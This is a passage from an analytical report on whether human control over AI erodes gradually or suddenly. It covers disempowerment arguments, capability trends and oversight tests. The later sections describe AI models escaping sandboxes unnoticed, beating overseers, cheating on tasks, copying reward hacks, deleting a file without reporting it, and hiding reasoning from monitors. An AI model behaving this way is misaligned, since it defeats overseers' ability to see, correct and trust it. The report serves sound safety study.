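The formula also doesn't establish that risk rises smoothly. If control is a contest, the risk might stay low while *G* is negative and jump once it turns positive. The threshold would then depend on both capability and oversight, so two countries with identical AI could reach it years apart. The gap is a useful reminder that better oversight can reduce risk, but it's compatible with both a sharp threshold and a gradual loss of control.

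### Why people might not turn back

The obvious objection is that people would see what was happening. No single insurer can afford to keep its assessors, but all 20 could agree to keep theirs, or a regulator could require them to.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the pressures in different parts of society reinforce each other. The people who would have to write the rule also face lobbying, rely on AI for advice, and want the growth that AI brings. Prosperity could also hide the problem. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and informed observers to disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that each loss of control may be too small to detect before people have given up their authority, though it suggests that long-term statistical monitoring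 might reveal the trend.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these accounts leave out society's ability to fight back. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that worsens the loss of control, but none that slows or reverses it. Yet people organise, and they react to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Jedlička recalls the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. By the same logic, a rumour that AI was refusing valid claims could empty an automated insurer within days. "Social singularity" is Jedlička's term for an abrupt upheaval that people set off because they expect AI to reach a critical point. Society could therefore change course suddenly even if the technology improved only gradually.

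This is a fair criticism of any forecast of steady decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because firms need customers' money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these forms of leverage. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while people still had economic power, but that is also when the harm would be hardest to see.

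Tom Davidson draws a more optimistic conclusion from the slow pace in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup was apparent, it might be too late to respond, whereas a gradual process would give people years to understand it, with increasingly capable AI to help them. He concludes that much of the work can wait. Davidson is probably right that people will understand the problem better later, but in the insurance example, waiting from year 1 to year 8 makes the remedy a hundred times more expensive. Waiting is much safer if somebody preserves the fallback.

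### Tipping points in a gradual process

A slow build-up can end in a sudden failure, as it did in the Flash Crash. Suppose all 20 insurers in a market rent the same AI model, and 30% of claims are so urgent that late payment would bankrupt households or close hospitals. The share of claims that staff could handle without AI falls by five percentage points a year. A failure of the shared model causes delays while that share is above 30%, but bankruptcies once it drops below. The market may look no different on the day it passes this point, because the effect appears only when the model fails.

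This is roughly what Kasirzadeh means by accumulative risk, though *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* doesn't specify where the critical level lies. Chin also stresses that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disproportionately large failure. Kulveit and colleagues list looking for such tipping points among their research priorities. People's dependence on AI may be harder for outsiders to observe than the capability of a new model.

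The second half of *What failure looks like* also has a tipping point. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems would make themselves useful in order to gain it. They would have reason to behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Christiano thinks this collective failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest, and describes it as a "rapid phase transition". This resembles the treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems and that years of growing dependence make it possible.

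The gradual phase might also be short enough that an onlooker could reasonably call the loss of control sudden. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano agreed that human control would probably deteriorate quickly, and guessed that a takeover by robots might follow on the order of a year after things went wrong.

Some warning signs could even be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over tasks one after another until none remain, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A plausible reason is that cheap machine work initially makes the remaining human work more valuable, until too few human tasks are left. Rising pay would then be consistent with either a healthy labour market or the early part of the decline.

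### Does gradual loss need misaligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues say that solving misalignment in individual AI systems, so that each pursues the aims its developers or users want, wouldn't be enough to protect people from disempowerment. An insurer's AI could maximise the company's profits, as intended, while the market as a whole served people less and less well.

Davidson disagrees, arguing that the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. When wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default those owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might drive their pay down to subsistence, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. Truthful AI advisers would warn the heads of the leading states and companies that they were about to lose power. These leaders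 could probably agree on how to avoid it, because there are only dozens of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The argument about ownership is strong against the claim that everyone would become poor, but weaker against the claim that people would lose control. Property and taxation protect people only while a state enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent their citizens. Owning assets also doesn't guarantee control over them. Christiano imagines investors who still own their shares but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their decisions matter. That case supports Davidson's main point, though, because advisers who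 deceive their employers are misaligned.

If power ended up with a few dozen people, nearly everyone else would have lost control, but humans would still be in control. A foreign government might regard a rival ruled by a small, AI-backed elite as very dangerous even though that elite was firmly in charge.

The most distinctive version of gradual loss requires AI that is slightly misaligned and doesn't seek power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output departs from human values. It isn't clear that this could last. Davidson expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, at more than 100 times human speed. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would help fix the remaining misalignment. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would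 again be an AI seeking power. Carl Shulman made a similar objection to Christiano in 2019, predicting that the world would end up at one extreme or the other.

Davidson nevertheless found the best case for gradual disempowerment more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful products lose market share, and people come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects. The number of competitors matters a great deal because 20 companies and several blocs would find it much harder to coordinate than two states and a handful of companies.

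### The view that institutions will adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this is likely. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool whose effects depend on the people and organisations that use it. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises their argument that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them take different amounts of time, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. On their view, assessors in the insurance market would become supervisors, regulators would learn from early mistakes, and courts would make insurers pay for claims they wrongly refused.

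Some economic evidence fits this view. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) discusses figures that the journalist Derek Thompson had used to support their view of the labour market. Economic growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures count against a rapid takeover of the economy. They are weaker evidence against gradual loss, because wages also rise at first in the model in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

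Slow adoption helps by giving institutions time, but it doesn't determine how they use it. An insurer that automates over 20 years may end up with as few assessors as one that does it in five. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would spread quickly, and that controlling it without aligning it would not be enough. Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, also accepts a limit to the theory, which holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The main critics of the gradual picture therefore leave room for a sharp break.

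Their current position relies less on adaptation happening by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but say these need serious reform, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow US federal policymaking for some of that neglect.

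A law could make the insurers more resilient by requiring each to keep enough trained assessors to settle urgent claims by hand. Because all 20 would bear the cost, none would lose customers to the others by complying. But foreign insurers would be exempt, so a government that passed such a law alone would put its own insurers at a disadvantage.

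## Measurements: how smoothly capability and automated AI research are growing

Several groups now measure how fast AI is improving and how much of AI research it does. Their measurements mostly show steady growth, which has sped up since late 2025 but has not jumped suddenly. However, they measure capability rather than control, and some of the smoothness comes from how researchers construct the measures.

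### Time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

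chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The model may take much less or more time than a person does.

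METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

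Growth has therefore sped up a great deal, but without an obvious leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

The exact shape of the curve depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

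Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about an hour, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may come from measuring tasks in human time. This can't explain why growth stayed fast after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

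*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

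The tasks also favour work that is easy to check. METR tried some tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with company figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A forecast of automated research that relied on METR's curve alone could therefore date its arrival far too early.

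### When a smooth gain looks like a jump

Researchers have mistaken smooth growth in AI capability for jumps before. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) listed abilities, such as three-digit addition, that smaller models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from pass-or-fail scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly when partly right answers earned some credit.

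If a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10. That chance rises from 0.1% to only 11% as *p* goes from 50% to 80%, then to 90% as *p* reaches 99%. Someone who checks only whole answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump in ability.

The reply explains why the jumps appeared, but pass-or-fail scoring is sometimes appropriate. An AI that had to get past ten safeguards in a row would gain nothing from getting past only nine. If its chance at each were independent, a steady improvement in skill would produce the same kind of steep rise in its chance of getting past all ten. METR's time horizon wouldn't show this rise, because it averages over many tasks of different lengths.

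### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of pace

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend and 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Within days, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

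Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers unreleased models, depart further from trend. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the rate rose from roughly 15 points a year to 29.

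That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the change wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

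The graph may also contain a jump. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew it and found that the scores also fit a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The commenter accepts METR's argument that a jump alone wouldn't fit. The remaining interpretations matter for forecasting because repeating a jump that came from building a larger model would require another larger model, while AI-assisted research could keep raising the growth rate. The published scores cover too few models to decide between them.

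### Code output and research speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Automation was gradual but sped up twice: output per engineer had been flat for four years, began to climb when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster when Claude could work alone for longer.

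Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even eight times as much *useful* code would make research less than eight times as fast. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. A week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 weeks, so they work only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that slower tasks limit overall speed, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Better algorithms are also only one source of AI progress, since companies keep adding computing power for training.

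Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If AI has roughly doubled the overall pace while computing power grows as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour must have sped up by the square of that, four to nine times. Keeping up the new pace gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses that today's figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Both figures are much higher than the 1.8 in the example above, so if Cotra is right, AI must be speeding up much other research work besides coding.

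### Research judgement

AI is strongest at research when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

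Anthropic also tried to measure judgement more directly. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that models' judgement is improving than that it has caught up with researchers'.

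Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that graders marked six models by hand on tasks drawn from the organisation's research, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

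A gap of 17 points between models with the same index score is a reason not to infer research ability from a general capability curve, or to assume that the last human tasks will be automated at the same pace as the rest. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research a lot without good taste. It also suspects that taste may be just another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

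### Where companies draw the line

AI companies have had to set thresholds along these gradual changes, because they promise in their safety policies to take stronger precautions once AI speeds up research enough. According to Cotra, the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is met when progress is running, or is expected to run, at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is much harder to reach. One sign of reaching it is making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

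The twofold and fivefold speedups in progress are chosen points on a continuous scale, and nothing in the growth models changes at either one. A company can still use such a threshold to commit itself in advance, provided it can tell when it has crossed it.

It has proved difficult to tell whether Anthropic has met the threshold. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

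METR had raised a more basic objection in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not the argument, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially *before* full automation. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a "no".

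The same objection applies to governments that treat full automation as the critical point. If METR's later estimate is right, one leading company doubled its pace while people were still choosing the research problems. Anthropic's July test avoids this mistake by measuring pace instead of the share of work that AI does, but a change of pace only becomes clear some time after it happens.

### Forecasts for 2027

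The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has drawn the boldest conclusions from these measurements. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather use without any human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

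Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, though he was then the member who expected one soonest. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters infer from it that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance for November 2026. They then used several methods to project when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

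| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Adjust the group's full model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

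Much of the data comes from one company, and some of it is staff's impressions of their own productivity, so the close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first four methods extend a smooth trend to a level the forecasters defined, so they don't detect a threshold.

The group's record gives some reason for caution, though it has erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether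 any finite horizon would.

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 wouldn't by itself mean an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the new evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling of pace without a severe chip shortage counts against the most pessimistic economic models. A shortage could still start to slow progress later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the argument that chips will be a bottleneck.

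### What overseers can learn from a smooth curve

Steady growth lets developers predict roughly how capable the next model will be, so they can prepare tests and safeguards for it. They can also predict how quickly those tests will go out of date.

But none of these curves includes the strength of safeguards, so a capability curve could show no break at the point where a treacherous turn becomes advantageous for an AI. Tests of how models behave provide more direct evidence about such a turn than measures of what they can do.

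A change of pace can also go unnoticed for months on a smooth curve. A company gaining 29 points a year instead of 15 is only 3.5 points further ahead after three months, less than the 5 points by which a single model beat Epoch AI's record in November. METR dated the change at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later, after seeing internal data that no foreign government could expect to see. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that would show a rival state how close a company is to automating its research might therefore also help that state catch up.

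## Tests of AI systems: does control weaken steadily as models improve?

Tests of AI systems don't show control weakening steadily as models become more capable. Recent models are better at getting past oversight when they try, and people can see less of what they are doing, but some of the newest models try much less often than older ones.

Control therefore depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well people can see it. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, shows how these combine. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what an AI can reach) while a program monitored their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the most weakly protected sandbox succeeded without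 raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

If Mythos 5.2 refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of its runs ended in an unnoticed escape (36% × 45%). The rate would be 45% for an equally skilled model that never refused and zero for one that always refused. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. The newest model in the study, whose developer AISI didn't name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so even the ability to escape unnoticed doesn't rise with every new model.

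### When a weaker AI oversees a stronger one

Developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, because people can't check everything that large numbers of AI agents produce. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the supervisor falls further behind. They had language models play four games in which an attacker tries to get past an overseer, and rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale familiar from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

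1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* is the overseer's rating at that game and *H* is the attacker's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared skill at each game with general capability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The table shows their estimates for an attacker 400 points ahead in general capability.

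| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates already account for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and success becomes even less likely as the gap grows.

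The curve could be smooth or bend sharply, depending on how general capability turns into skill at a particular task. Engels and colleagues expected skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to attempt the task, then rise in a straight line, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. For example, an overseer's skill rating might stay at 1,000 while an attacker's stays at 600 until its general capability reaches 1,200, then rises by two points for each further point of capability and levels off at 1,400.

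| Attacker's general capability | Attacker's skill at the task | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 91% |
| 1,300 | 800 | 76% |
| 1,400 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 1,400 | 9% |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 9% |

Anyone who had tested attackers only up to 1,200 would have seen no decline and might have concluded that oversight was secure. If new models arrived 50 points apart, the fall from 91% to 9% would take eight releases, leaving time to react, but a single 400-point leap would make the same fall look like a threshold.

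Engels and colleagues found this three-stage pattern in a simple counting game. In the four oversight games, they mostly describe skill as rising steadily or staying flat. Their estimates for large capability gaps extend the fitted lines and assume that skill never levels off, so those estimates are smooth partly by assumption.

The results are more encouraging when the overseer and attacker are equally capable. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but no better as attackers, and in Mafia overseers improved faster than attackers. Attackers gained more only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models produced more flaws that worked, but not ones that were harder to spot. However, these were models from 2025 or earlier, playing roles that researchers had assigned. A model with its own aims might try harder or behave quite differently.

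Even if the overseer's odds stay the same from one generation of models to the next, the risk accumulates. If oversight of each generation fails with probability *p*, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) generations.

If each new generation of AI carries a 5% risk of loss of control, the chance of having kept control falls to 50% after about 13.5 generations. At two generations a year, that would take nearly seven years. If automated research produced a new generation every month, it would take just over a year, even though the risk per generation stayed at 5%.

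### Better models that misbehave less

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which a model uses login credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a rate of 39% for Mythos 5, but 3.3% for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

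The later models were at least as capable as the earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cybersecurity test the card covers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws than its predecessors. The later models were therefore more able to break out, but they did so about a twelfth as often.

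A comparison across companies also shows little connection between capability and misbehaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

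| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

More capable models might cheat less because they can do more tasks honestly. That may explain part of the pattern, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index, and their cheating rates differ fivefold. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in how companies train their models are a likely reason. Training can also do harm. In an August Anthropic study mentioned in the same article, models that learned to cheat during training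 later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

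Cheating also inflated measures of capability in that experiment. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Two earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, far less than Kouremetis found. AISI treats the cheating rates in its own tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

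Models also don't improve in every respect at once. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 did well in the sandbox test but, when tested without its usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. A government judging whether a rival's AI was becoming safer could reach opposite conclusions from two tests of the same model.

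### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can change abruptly without any change in its abilities. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The habit carried over to a fresh problem, on which 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

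Catching the cheats helped less than one might hope. When an AI reviewer had visibly rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Whether cheating spreads may therefore depend on a threshold in how widely agents share their work. If two agents see each cheat and 44% of them copy it, one cheat leads to 0.88 more on average, and the behaviour dies out. If three see it, one cheat leads to 1.32 more, and the behaviour spreads. This estimate ignores agents that see several cheats and those that start cheating on their own. A company could cross such a threshold by reorganising its agents, without training a new model.

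### What overseers can still see

Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists a system's actions and outputs among the evidence for this. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model carries it out.

In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight of AI systems could deteriorate, drawing on 25 expert interviews (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, it had evidence from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

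One of these changes looks more like a jump than a steady trend. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The best earlier model solved problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40, 凤凰网 reports. That is nearly three doublings, though the times are estimates and, like METR's time horizons, only a rough guide to difficulty for AI. As models get better at this, they can do more reasoning that their overseers cannot read.

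In the same tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing this over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models leave out content this way in ordinary use.

Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on preparing for recursive self-improvement, also described GPT-6 as "an important decrease in monitorability" and a large jump in capability, according to the technology news site The Stack. Carroll wants developers to agree on common limits so that they don't compete by giving up the ability to monitor their models. Such limits would need a common measure of monitorability. OpenAI has released some of its tests and a metric that multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flagged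 everything would score zero.

Developers can also accidentally make it harder to see what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which looked like better behaviour. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because it had learned, in part, to stop mentioning them. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

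The Google result is evidence against a simple rule that visibility falls as capability rises, because a training mistake caused the loss of visibility. It also makes falling misbehaviour rates harder to trust. If a monitor relies on written reasoning, the measured rate could fall merely because the model reveals less in that reasoning.

### When a model suspects a test

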